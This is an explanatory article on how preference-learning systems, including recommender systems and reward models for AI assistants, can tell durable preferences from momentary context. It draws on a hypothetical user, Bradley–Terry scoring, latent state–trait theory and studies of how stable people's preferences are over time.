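# Separating durable preferences from momentary context when learning human values from behavior

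## What makes a preference durable rather than a product of the moment?

Preference learning is the estimation of what people want from the choices they make, such as which of two answers they prefer, how many stars they give a film, which link they click, or which song they play to the end. Recommender systems depend on it, and developers of AI assistants use it both to train their models and to fit an assistant to one person. But a choice can also depend on the occasion, such as whether the person is tired, whether it is December, or whether somebody else is coming to dinner. A *durable preference* is one that the person would still show after the present mood, session, season or role has passed. A session is one continuous stretch of use, such as an evening of listening or a single conversation. *Context* is anything about the occasion that affects the choice but is not part of the durable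 preference. The data nearly always contain the choice but only sometimes the context, so a system that learns from them has to estimate how much of the behavior it observed will last.

A hypothetical user, Ruth, uses one assistant for work questions, food orders and music. During a week of deadlines, she tells it to keep its answers to two lines. That Friday a friend comes to dinner, and Ruth orders vegetarian food, although she eats meat. Every December she plays holiday music for weeks, then stops in January. Two years after the dinner, she gives up meat for good.

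### Five cases

Ruth's request for two-line answers comes from a *momentary state*, in this case a shortage of time, and no longer applies once the week ends. The vegetarian dinner is a case of *acting for someone else*. It reflects the guest's needs and reveals little about Ruth except that she looks after her guests. In describing *HabitusMem*, a memory system for AI assistants, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the same point about a gift chosen for a friend. Ruth's holiday music is a *seasonal preference*, which returns at regular times, such as every December or every Monday morning. If a learner deleted it on 10 January, the mistake would not show until the next holiday season.

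When someone gives up meat, her durable preference itself changes. This is *preference drift*, which can be sudden or gradual. Her old liking for meat becomes a *superseded preference*, and the meatless diet is now her *durable preference* because it holds when she is busy, in any season, and whoever is at the table. Her liking for meat was also durable while it lasted, since a durable preference has to last beyond a particular occasion but need not be permanent.

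*TransMem* (2026), a paper on retrieving personal memories, observes that outdated preferences, passing states and current intentions often coexist across interleaved conversations. Designers draw the lines between them in different places. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark of how memory affects the variety of an assistant's answers, excludes passing emotions and one-off requests from what it counts as clear and stable preferences. It also excludes anything that concerns only tone or length, so it would exclude Ruth's two-line answers even if she had always wanted them.

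Lu and colleagues' system records each claim about the user with the evidence for it, its scope (the situations where it applies) and its status, rather than applying a single yes-or-no test. The vegetarian dinner has a narrow scope (meals with that friend), while Ruth's old liking for meat has a wide scope and the status "superseded". The system also allows for retracted claims, which the user has asked the assistant to stop using but which may still be true of her.

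It can be hard to tell a preference that comes with a role from a real change in the person. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who likes Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive, and from then on prefers direct frameworks. The paper counts this as a change of preference, and in its survey of 160 people, such changes followed 17.5 percent of life events. But a job is also a role, and she might go back to Socratic discussion when she retires. Which description fits better depends on how far ahead the system has to predict. An assistant preparing next month's answers can treat a preference tied to a five-year job as permanent.

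### How machines learn from choices

The simplest data are comparisons. Somebody sees two options, A and B, and picks one. The standard way to turn many such picks into numbers is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score r and assumes that the chance of choosing A over B is a logistic function of the difference between the scores:

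P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a chance of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Suppose Ruth, in her meat-eating years, has a score of 2 for lamb curry and 1 for chickpea curry. Offered both, she orders the lamb about 73 times in 100. A learner works backwards from 73 lamb orders and 27 chickpea orders to the gap, which is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or almost exactly 1. It can recover only the gap, since scores of 12 and 11 would produce the same orders. For this reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of how much somebody values something.

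An assistant can produce endlessly many answers, so nobody can keep a table of their scores. Developers instead train a neural network to compute a score r(q, y) for any response y to any prompt q. For each comparison in the data, training penalizes the network by

−log P(chosen response over rejected response)

and adjusts it to make the average penalty small. Each step raises the score of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and the adjustment is largest where the network had the pair the wrong way round. The result is a *reward model*, a model trained on human judgments to score outputs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out its place in the recipe for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The developers first taught a language model to follow instructions from about 10,000 examples. They then trained a reward model on comparisons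 for some 33,000 prompts, and finally trained the language model, on about 31,000 prompts, to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Recipes now run through many more rounds. Where a reward model serves as the target, though, any passing circumstance that shaped its scores also shapes the assistant.

Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimization. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method's training objective still comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, so it makes the same assumptions.

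Clicks, purchases and plays are also choices, but the user never says what she turned down. The designer has to decide what that was (perhaps the links above the one she clicked, or the songs she skipped) and how strongly a play indicates liking. Spotify's help page *exclude playlists or tracks from your taste profile* describes the profile as the company's "interpretation of your taste based on what you listen to". Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) explains that listeners can correct that interpretation because people also play music to fall asleep or entertain children, and some share accounts.

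*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several assumptions behind the Bradley–Terry formula: one number captures everything that matters about an option, only the difference between two numbers affects the choice, preferences are never circular, and each comparison is independent of the others and unaffected by who made it. The guide adds that real data often violate these assumptions. The problem for Ruth is that each dish has a fixed score and the formula has no term for the occasion.

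Suppose 25 of Ruth's 100 orders were for vegetarian guests and the other 75 for herself. She orders lamb about 55 times, so the fitted gap falls from 1 to about 0.2 and the model predicts lamb 55 percent of the time. That figure is correct as an average over the hundred orders, but it is too low for Ruth's own meals, where she picks lamb 73 percent of the time, and too high for her guests, who never eat it. Another thousand orders in the same proportions would only narrow the uncertainty around that average.

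A reward model for an assistant is slightly better off, because its score depends on the prompt. If Ruth types that a vegetarian friend is coming, the network can use that information. The difficulty is *hidden context*, which affected the feedback but is not in the training data. Hidden context often includes the date. Son and colleagues point out that standard methods assume preferences don't change, so a real change over the years looks like labeling noise. They add time to the score, writing it as r(x, a, t) for response a to prompt x at time t. This lets the model represent Ruth giving up meat, but not the effect of a guest she doesn't mention.

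### Stable level, occasion and error

Psychologists met this problem long before there were recommender systems. An anxious answer on a questionnaire may come from an anxious person or from a bad morning. Latent state–trait theory, the branch of measurement theory that deals with the question, splits each observation into three parts. In simplified notation:

y = t + s + e

Here t is the person's stable level, s is the effect of the occasion on that person, and e is measurement error. Suppose Ruth rates long, detailed answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Her stable level is 5, but a deadline lowers her rating by 3 and a careless tap raises it by 1, so the system records a 3. The best forecast of her rating in a quiet week next month is still 5.

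Researchers cannot split a single rating into a stable level, an effect of the occasion, and error, but they can estimate these parts from repeated ratings. Over many occasions, the effects of the occasion and the errors tend to cancel out, which leaves the stable level. To separate the effect of the occasion from error, researchers ask several questions on the same occasion, because a mood shifts all the answers together, whereas an error affects only one. Nacke and Mayer (2025), in *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory*, work through an example in which 114 working adults rated how well adjectives such as "glorious" and "powerful" fitted them "right now", twice a day on up to 20 occasions.

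With the parts separated, one can ask how large each is. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of all variation in a measure that comes from stable differences between people:

ICC = Var(t) / (Var(t) + Var(s) + Var(e))

*Predictors of affect across social contexts* interprets an intraclass correlation of .60 as meaning that 60 percent of the variation is between people and 40 percent is fluctuation within them. Published correlations differ a good deal depending on what is measured. Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026), in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, cite research with values from .18 to .33 for momentary expressions of personality, while *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* reports .45 to .59 for personal values.

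A good measure can have a low intraclass correlation. Nacke and Mayer note that a questionnaire about anxiety as a trait should reflect mostly stable differences, while one about anxiety at this moment should vary mostly with the occasion. The correlation also does not measure how durable any one person's preference is. If every user wanted truthful answers equally strongly and for life, the variance of t would be zero and so would the intraclass correlation, even though each user's preference would be completely durable.

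The stable level, t, can also change. *A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models* defines it as a person's true mean at a given time, so Ruth may have a different t at forty than she had at thirty-eight. One new observation isn't enough to distinguish drift, which is a change in t, from the effect of a deadline, which is a value of s.

### When the response to context is itself stable

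Mischel and Shoda (1995) argued in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* that people differ in stable "if this situation, then that behavior" patterns as well as in their average behavior. These patterns are lost when researchers average over many occasions and discard the remaining variation, as the three-part formula suggests and as personality psychologists did for decades.

Their main evidence came from a summer camp for children aged 7 to 13. Over six weeks, researchers observed each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded how the child behaved in five recurring situations, including being teased by another child, warned by an adult and praised by an adult. They measured each child's behavior relative to what was usual in that situation, which removed the response that all the children shared. Then they compared each child's profile across the situations in two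 separate sets of observations. If the remaining variation were noise, the two profiles would not correlate on average. The mean correlations were .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for friendly, helpful talk. One child was reliably aggressive when an adult gave a warning, another when a child made a friendly approach. The correlations are modest and concern children's social behavior, so they show that such patterns exist but not how strong they are for preferences about food or the length of an answer.

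*Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026), a critique of simulated survey respondents, distinguishes these personal patterns from noise and from the response everyone has to a situation. Playing more holiday music in December, for example, is a response many people share. But under a deadline, Ruth wants a two-line answer, while a colleague may want a long one that leaves nothing to look up.

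A learner can find such a pattern only if it records the situation. Otherwise, the shared response and the personal one blend into the single term s, as Tinhof and Mayer (2025) explain in *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible*. If researchers measure the same people repeatedly in the same named situations, they can estimate a separate stable level for each person in each situation. Tinhof and Mayer illustrate the method with 425 people who described their emotional stability offline and online, on two occasions about eleven days apart. For Ruth, the method would replace one preferred answer length with two, one for deadline weeks and one for all other weeks.

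The request for two-line answers was passing, but the rule "if there is a deadline, keep it short" may be durable, in which case it will matter again at the next deadline. Similarly, the music looks like an episode after one December but like a habit after three.

### Two opposite errors

A learner can mistake a passing choice for a lasting preference. Ruth's assistant then keeps giving two-line answers in the quiet month that follows, when she is trying to understand a mortgage, and suggests vegetarian restaurants although she still likes lamb. It can also mistake a real change for a passing one. Two years later, when Ruth's tastes have changed, the assistant keeps suggesting lamb because hundreds of old orders outweigh a few new ones. Li and colleagues stress that an assistant can retrieve exactly what the user once said and still serve a preference she has outgrown.

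Guarding against one error tends to expose the learner to the other. Ruth's dinner for her friend and her first dinner after giving up meat may be the same dish from the same restaurant on the same weekday, so only the date distinguishes them in the order history. If the assistant waits for five vegetarian orders in a row before revising its estimate, one guest won't mislead it, but with weekly orders it will keep lamb at the top of the list for another month after Ruth stops eating it. If it revises after a single order, it will adapt to her new diet in the first week, but it would also have wrongly concluded that she was vegetarian two years earlier, when her friend came to dinner.

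## How much do people's preferences vary from one occasion to the next?

If people rarely stray from what they usually want, an assistant can treat one unexpected vegetarian dinner order as good evidence of a new diet, but if they stray every week, the order is weak evidence. Researchers have measured this variation in two ways. Some change one feature of the occasion and see whether choices change with it. Others ask the same people the same question again days or weeks later.

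### Hunger and other passing states

In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a healthy or unhealthy snack to receive a week later. They approached some workers just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry, and scheduled the deliveries for the same two times of day. When the snack was due in the late afternoon, 78 percent of the hungry workers chose an unhealthy one, compared with 56 percent of those who had just eaten. When it was due after lunch, the figures were 42 and 26 percent.

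The time of delivery thus made a difference of 30 to 36 percentage points. That is reasonable, since a hungry person may well enjoy a chocolate bar more, and "if hungry, then chocolate" can be a stable pattern of the kind Mischel and Shoda described. But hunger at the moment of choice made a further difference of 16 to 22 points, even though it would have passed long before the snack arrived.

George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin built a model of this error in 2003. They called it *projection bias*: people expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more than they will. Let u(c, s) be the value of consuming c in a future state s, such as being full, and let s′ be the person's state now. The person predicts

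predicted u(c, s) = (1 − α) · u(c, s) + α · u(c, s′)

where α runs from 0, for someone who foresees her tastes perfectly, to 1, for someone who assumes that the present state will last. Suppose crisps are worth 8 to Ruth when she is hungry and 2 when she is full, while an apple is worth 4 either way. On a hungry Tuesday she orders a snack for Saturday, just after lunch. If her α is 0.4, she predicts that the crisps will be worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she orders them. On Saturday she would rather have the apple. An assistant therefore can't get around the problem of context simply by asking Ruth what she will want next month, because her answer depends partly on how she feels today.

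Projection bias presupposes that people have tastes to mispredict, but the psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no ready-made preference and construct one when asked, so the way of asking affects the answer. The classic evidence is preference reversal, in which many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small win over one with a small chance of a large win, but demand a higher price to sell the second. No single pair of Bradley–Terry scores fits both responses. George Stigler and Gary Becker took nearly the opposite position in 1977. As Li and colleagues summarize it, tastes are stable, and an apparent change of taste reflects a person's accumulated experience with a good.

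Asking people the same question repeatedly can help show whether their preferences are closer to being fixed or to being built from scratch each time. If preferences are fixed, answers should vary mainly when the options are almost equally good, but if people build them from scratch, answers should vary even when one option is far better than the other.

### Asking the same moral question again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Short profiles gave details such as the years of life the transplant would add and the time each patient had already waited. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, and the researchers shuffled the layout to make the repetition harder to notice. They measured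 stability as the share of occasions on which a person gave their more frequent answer to a repeated pair, so the lowest possible score was 50 percent.

In the larger of the two studies, with 52 people in the analysis, stability was about 99 percent on three pairs of patients where almost everyone favored the same one, and 86 to 88 percent on three pairs that divided the participants. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the changes, because people took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice (a median of 8 seconds, compared with 6).

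Answers also varied more when a person's fitted scores for the two patients were close together, which the Bradley–Terry model predicts even if the scores never change. Under the model, a person picks the favored patient 86 percent of the time when the gap between scores is fixed at 1.8, and 99 percent of the time when it is fixed at 4.6. Someone can therefore answer inconsistently for two weeks without any change of preference. The pattern counts against the strongest reading of Slovic, since people's answers were stable in the clear cases, but it is compatible with a milder reading in which people work out their answer on the spot when the options are nearly tied.

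Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and checked how often two models of the same person made the same choice on new pairs. They agreed about 80 percent of the time, compared with 73 to 75 percent for models of different people. The difference is small partly because each model in the first group learned from a single session, while each model in the second learned from all of a participant's sessions, and models trained on fewer answers tend to disagree more. Even when the researchers generated the answers from one fixed rule, the session models agreed only 88 percent of the time. They take the gap between 80 and 88 percent as evidence that people change how they decide. Some of the gap could also come from close calls, which a person may decide differently each time but a fixed rule always decides the same way.

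A larger study found signs of small, real changes in people's preferences. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) put similar kidney decisions to 404 people in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers again fitted a model to each person's answers in each session, and two models of the same person agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −.12). Random error would lower the agreement between any two sessions equally, so this decline suggests that some people had changed how they decided, though fatigue or practice could have contributed. Only these 404 of the 1,410 participants gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and people who keep coming back may be steadier than those who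 drop out.

The instability was concentrated in part of the group. Keswani and colleagues classed 147 participants as steady in both their answers and their fitted models, and 153 as unsteady in both. When they trained a Bradley–Terry model with a neural network on each person's answers, its error rate averaged 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group. That group's errors also tended to increase with the number of questions since training.

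Over successive sessions, many of the others relied more heavily on the one or two features that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. The participants may have been getting tired, in which case a learner should trust their early answers. Or they may have been working out what they cared about, which is close to Slovic's idea, and then the later answers are the better guide.

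### Risk attitudes and values

Researchers who study attitudes to risk usually report the correlation between people's scores on two occasions. According to *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, a paper on measures of uncertainty preference, the occasions are usually 7 to 14 days apart, and a correlation of .8 counts as evidence that a measure is reliable. Under the three-part formula from the previous section, this correlation equals the intraclass correlation if nobody's stable level changes between the two occasions and the overall spread of scores stays the same.

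Choices in gambling tasks correlate across visits at well below .8. *Valuation in major depression is intact and stable in a non-learning environment* reports risk preferences estimated from a gambling task at each of four visits. The correlations between visits averaged .57 for 28 people without a psychiatric diagnosis and .54 for 47 people with major depression, so slightly more than half the variation in the estimates was stable. Each group's average risk preference did not change detectably between visits. A learner could therefore rely on one visit to estimate a population's average, but not to estimate an individual's preference.

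*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 358 measures of risk preference covering 579,114 respondents. People's descriptions of their own risk-taking were more stable than their behavior in choice tasks, although the results differed by age and by area of life, such as investment or drinking. Self-reports are not necessarily more accurate because they are more stable. Someone who describes herself as cautious is probably averaging over many remembered occasions, and may also be repeating a settled view of herself, while a single bet also reflects her mood and mistakes at the time. Recommender systems and reward models learn mostly from individual choices, which are less stable than self-reports.

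The intraclass correlations for personal values among Dutch adults, mentioned in the previous section, were .45 to .59, about the same range as those for the gambling tasks. These figures may understate how stable a person's values are, because measurement error lowers them, and so does any agreement between people about what matters.

### Everyday preferences over thirteen weeks

The human study that Li and colleagues released with HorizonBench covers preferences closer to what an assistant needs to know than those about kidneys and gambles. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys, about two weeks apart, and each time rated the same 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. Some were concrete, such as tastes in food or daily routines, and others concerned values, such as attitudes to planning, risk or work. In every survey, participants also described a new experience they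 had planned for the next two weeks, then named and rated six preferences that it might affect. In the next survey, they reported whether the event had happened and rated the six again. The dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

Li and colleagues counted an event as changing a person's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. That happened after 17.5 percent of the 470 events in the main estimate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 13.2 to 21.9 percent. The figure depends heavily on how large a move has to be:

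| Smallest move that counts | Share of events that qualify | Average size of the moves that count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 1.57 points |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 2.60 points |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 3.64 points |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 4.45 points |

One could report from the same data that new experiences change people's preferences most of the time or that they hardly ever do. Li and colleagues chose three points to capture large changes, because they needed to decide how often the simulated users in their test of AI models should switch to a clearly different preference. Three points is a sensible choice for that purpose, but it is not a natural boundary between changing and staying the same. The upper limit of five ratings also excludes events after which all six ratings moved, so the 69.6 percent understates how often at least two ratings moved by a point or more.

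Some of these moves would have happened without the event, because people's ratings vary over two weeks anyway. If every rating independently had a 13 percent chance of moving three points or more for no lasting reason, about 18 percent of events would qualify by chance, and an average of 2.2 ratings would move in those events. Li and colleagues observed an average of 2.61, so the real moves clustered more than independent errors would. Genuine changes would produce this clustering, but so would a bad mood on the day of the second survey or a few participants who rate erratically.

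The best check would be to compare events that happened with events that fell through. If Ruth's ratings of outdoor activities moved as much after a cancelled camping trip as after a real one, the trip could not have caused the change. Li and colleagues left cancelled, postponed and delayed events out of their main estimate. This is understandable for estimating the rate of change after real events, but it leaves the 17.5 percent without a baseline. The dataset records the status of all 960 planned events, so other researchers can make the comparison.

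The estimate also doesn't show how long the changes lasted, since it compares one rating before the event with one about two weeks later. Suppose Ruth rates camping 3 before her first trip and 6 afterwards. This counts as a three-point change whether she has discovered a lifelong hobby or is still pleased about one sunny weekend. The participants kept rating the event-linked preferences in later surveys, so the data could show how many of the changes persisted, at least until the thirteenth week.

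The participants differ from the general population in ways that could affect the result. About 87 percent worked in data annotation or AI training, nearly all were under 40, and 80 percent were single. People who rate things for a living might be unusually consistent, or might rush through surveys, and young single adults may have less settled routines. The participants also chose the events and the six preferences themselves. Because they picked new experiences and tastes those experiences seemed likely to affect, the rate for an ordinary preference in an ordinary fortnight is probably lower.

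The same people also predicted their own ratings for the later surveys. Projection bias implies that these predictions should be too close to their present ratings, so the dataset allows a direct test of the bias on everyday preferences.

### Does context explain three quarters of the variation?

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) gives a much larger estimate of the influence of context. Its dataset, Chameleon, contains 5,001 posts by 1,667 Reddit users, each of whom contributed three posts from three different communities. The researchers scored every post on 26 scales for personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk, and concluded that 72 to 74 percent of the variation was between posts by the same person rather than between people.

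The researchers extracted features from each post with software that matches words against emotion and social dictionaries, and separately with a language model that looks for psychological patterns. They then had GPT-4o, rather than the users, answer the questionnaires as if it had written the post. Each step adds error, and the 72 to 74 percent includes all of it, because they estimated the effect of the occasion and the measurement error as a single quantity.

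The error appears to be large. When the two methods scored the same trait in the same posts, the scores correlated only .06 on average. If both methods measured the trait well, that correlation should be high. Harry and colleagues reply that the methods produce similar overall profiles for a person, with an average correlation of .71 across the 26 scales within a post. But most people's posts score higher on benevolence than on gambling with either method. This shared pattern would produce a high correlation across scales even if neither method could distinguish one user from another.

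Harry and colleagues also argue against noise as the explanation because the stable share was similar on all 26 scales and with both methods, at 25 to 31 percent. They expected noise to give more scattered results. But with three posts per person, noise alone would also give similar shares across scales. If every score were random, with a variance of 1, the average of a user's three scores would still differ between users, with a variance of 1/3. Treating this variance as real differences between people gives a stable share of (1/3) / (1/3 + 1), or 25 percent, on every scale. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that sampling error inflates the stable share, and they call their 26 percent a likely upper bound.

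In later work on the same posts, Harry and Feng corrected for this inflation on five personality traits and found an average stable share of only 1.3 percent. Adding the inflation back gives 25.7 percent, almost exactly the original result for the dictionary method. They interpret the correction as showing that nearly all the variation comes from people changing between situations. If so, how anxious a person sounds in one post would be almost useless for predicting how anxious they sound in another. Direct measurements of momentary personality put the stable share much higher, at 18 to 33 percent in the research that Bauditz and colleagues cite. More likely, the scoring picked up little that was specific to each writer, since random scoring errors would also make writers look alike.

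Chameleon contains some real effects of context. With both methods, for example, posts in a forum for people with suicidal thoughts scored higher on neuroticism than posts in a general forum. But effects like this do not account for three quarters of the variation. How much they do account for is unknown, because separating a person's response to a community from error would require several posts by the same user in the same community. The scales also describe how people come across in writing, which is only loosely connected to what they would choose.

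### Which preferences vary least?

The studies use different measures, so their figures do not form a single ranking, but they can stand side by side:

| Kind of preference | Interval | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgments, clear cases | Up to ten sessions in two weeks | Usual answer about 99% of the time | Boerstler and colleagues |
| Moral judgments, disputed cases | Up to ten sessions in two weeks | Usual answer 86–88% of the time | Boerstler and colleagues |
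| Moral judgments, easy and hard cases | Three to five sessions in up to two weeks | Departure from usual answer 6–20% of the time | Keswani and colleagues |
| Risk-taking in a choice task | Four visits | Correlation between visits of .54 to .57 | *Valuation in major depression is intact and stable in a non-learning environment* |
| Everyday preferences linked to a new experience | About two weeks | Several large moves after 17.5% of events | Li and colleagues |

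Consistency differed most clearly between strong and weak preferences within one subject. The same people, judging the same sort of patients in the same fortnight, were almost perfectly consistent about some pairs and changed their minds about others. The table doesn't show that moral judgments in general are more stable than attitudes to risk, since a correlation between visits, like an intraclass correlation, can be low even if everyone gives nearly the same answer each time. For an assistant, the strength of a preference may therefore be a better guide to its stability than its subject is. Ruth's orders should be more predictable between lamb and a dish she hates than between two curries she likes almost equally.

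The short intervals are the larger limitation. Two weeks is long enough for a mood or a deadline to pass, and 13 weeks may be long enough for the excitement of a first camping trip to fade. But neither interval lasts a year, so we can't use these studies to tell a seasonal preference from a one-time change, or to estimate how many of Ruth's preferences would last through the two years between her friend's visit and her decision to give up meat.

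## Can behavior alone show which choices reflect durable preferences?

Suppose Ruth orders lamb 73 percent of the time in January but only 37 percent of the time in December, and her assistant sees only the list of orders. Her taste may have changed, with the gap between her scores for lamb and chickpea curry falling from 1 to about −0.5. Or she may like lamb as much as ever, but her vegetarian friend, who never came to dinner in January, came half the time in December. If the visits are unpredictable, each December order has a 37 percent chance of being lamb under both explanations, so the assistant cannot tell from the list which one is right.

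Statisticians call this an *identification problem*. Two explanations imply the same data, so more data of the same kind cannot show which is correct. Li and colleagues faced this problem when they designed HorizonBench. They concluded that real conversations cannot establish which answer a user would now prefer, because one conversation history can fit several sequences of preferences. Instead, they first chose how each simulated user's preferences would change and then generated conversations to match.

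### Can fixed tastes explain everything?

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and look for changes in prices, incomes and skills to explain every change in behavior.

In their theory, a household combines market goods with time and skill to produce what it ultimately wants, such as the enjoyment of music. Enjoyment has no market price, but it has a *shadow price*, which is the cost to the household of producing a little more of it. The amount of enjoyment depends on the hours spent listening and on a skill that grows with past listening, which they call consumption capital. As the skill grows, each hour yields more enjoyment, so the shadow price falls and people consume more enjoyment. To an observer, this looks like a growing taste for music, although only the shadow price has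 changed. With heroin, past use reduces the capital, so each dose yields less euphoria and the user may take more to compensate.

They explain habits and advertising similarly. Looking for a better shop takes time, so returning to the usual one is often sensible. An advertisement changes how much people believe they will get from a product, which lowers the shadow price of what they wanted all along.

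Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. But either an unmeasured shadow price or an unmeasured change in taste can explain any change in behavior, so neither assumption can be tested until somebody measures the price, the skill or the belief.

Part of the dispute makes no practical difference to a system that has to serve Ruth next month. If she has spent a year learning to enjoy opera, her preference for it is probably durable, whether the year changed her taste or built up her skill. The explanation does matter when the circumstance can reverse. If Ruth stopped ordering lamb because the price doubled, she should order it again when the price falls. A designer can therefore follow Stigler and Becker in looking for a changed circumstance before concluding that a taste has changed, without accepting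 their whole thesis.

### Did the earlier choice cause the later one?

People who played jazz last week are more likely to play it this week. In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, Heckman (1981) gives two explanations for such patterns. People may differ in lasting ways that the data don't record, or the experience itself may change what a person wants or can do, which he calls *true state dependence*. He calls the dependence *spurious* when lasting differences only make the experience appear to have had an effect.

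He illustrates the possibilities with urns of red and black balls. Let each listener own an urn and draw one ball every evening, with red meaning jazz:

- If all the urns are identical and everyone puts the ball back, past evenings tell us nothing about future ones.
- If the urns differ and everyone puts the ball back, a listener with many red draws probably has many red balls. Her past predicts her future but has no effect on it.
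- If the urns start out identical and each red draw adds more red balls, playing jazz makes more jazz likely.
- If a random handful of balls is swapped after every draw, whatever its color, recent evenings predict the next one better than distant evenings do.

For a learner, these four cases correspond to no personal taste, a fixed personal taste, a taste that grows with exposure, and drift unrelated to what the person played. The learner can't distinguish them using a survey from a single evening, but it can using a long history for each listener. A listener's chance of playing jazz stays constant if her urn never changes, but rises each time she plays it if playing adds red balls.

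Analysts who pool many people's histories have to give each person a separate baseline. Otherwise, because jazz lovers play more jazz every month, last month's plays will seem to cause this month's. Heckman showed how large this error can be, using data on the employment of married women in the United States from 1968 to 1970. For women aged 45 to 59, the estimated effect of recent work on current work was 1.46 when he ignored lasting differences between women and 0.136 when he allowed for them. For women aged 30 to 44, he found no reliable effect of recent work. A music service that made the same error would greatly overestimate how much playing jazz to people leads them to choose it later.

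The unrecorded differences between the women were long-lasting but not permanent, since the correlation between two years fell as the gap between them grew. Such results depend on what the analyst assumes about errors. *Classification error in dynamic discrete choice models* reports that Hyslop (1999) let errors carry over from one year to the next and found that lasting differences then mattered much less. Allowing for a fairly small number of misrecorded answers is enough to overturn his conclusions. Repeated observation narrows the possible explanations, but analysts still need assumptions to choose among those that remain.

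### Any preference can fit any behavior

These economists assume that people choose more or less sensibly, given what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what a learner can infer without that assumption. It describes a person by two hidden parts, a reward function R and a *planner* p. The reward function captures what the person wants, and the planner, which includes all the person's biases and mistakes, turns those wants into actions. The learner sees only the resulting behavior, π = p(R).

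They prove that for any behavior π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, they choose the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. The result holds even if the learner knows exactly what Ruth would do in every possible situation, so watching her for longer cannot help. Caution doesn't help much either, because whatever an assistant does on her behalf, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits her behavior.

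One might reply that such planners are absurd and that a learner should prefer the simplest explanation. Scientists often escape problems of this kind that way, but here it fails. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Consider three strange accounts of Ruth's orders:

- She wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does.
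- She wants exactly what she does at every moment and always succeeds.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does and always picks the worst option.

Each of these accounts requires little more than a description of Ruth's behavior, so in any reasonable programming language it is about as short as an explanation can be. One can also reverse both parts of any sensible account, so that Ruth dislikes everything she seemed to like and chooses whatever she likes least. The behavior is identical and the program is hardly any longer, so simplicity cannot distinguish Ruth's preferences from their exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they don't prove, that the sensible account is longer than the strange ones, because it has to specify the size and form of every human bias.

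Nobody believes that Ruth orders lamb because she hates it. That judgment depends on assumptions about how people work, which we could not learn from her order history, however long it was. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. They point out that people often agree about when somebody else is acting irrationally, so people must share many of these assumptions.

The proof matters less for judging whether a preference is durable than for judging whether it reflects what the person really values. Durability is a fact about future behavior, so a designer can wait for a quiet month and see whether Ruth still asks for two-line answers. Her behavior that month wouldn't settle what she values. If someone smokes every day for twenty years while wishing to quit, a learner could predict every cigarette without discovering the wish. An assistant that has to answer Ruth today can't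 wait, though, so it has to estimate from past occasions how much of her behavior will last.

### Ten clicks in one evening, or one on each of ten evenings

Splitting behavior into a stable level, an effect of the occasion and error shows which past observations help most. Harry and colleagues, for example, obtained an average stable share of .27 from their combined scores for Reddit posts. Suppose the remaining .73 consists of .53 from the session and .20 from error. This split is an assumption, and the .27 is probably too high, so the numbers only illustrate the arithmetic.

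Take the average of n choices spread evenly over k sessions. Its *reliability* is the share of the variation between people's averages that comes from their stable levels:

reliability = .27 / (.27 + .53/k + .20/n)

More choices reduce the error, but only more sessions reduce the effect of the session. Ten choices in one evening therefore give .27 / (.27 + .53 + .02) = .33, while one choice on each of ten evenings gives .27 / (.27 + .053 + .02) = .79.

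| Choices | Sessions | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | .27 |
| 10 | 1 | .33 |
| 1,000 | 1 | .34 |
| 2 | 2 | .43 |
| 10 | 10 | .79 |
| 25 | 25 | .90 |

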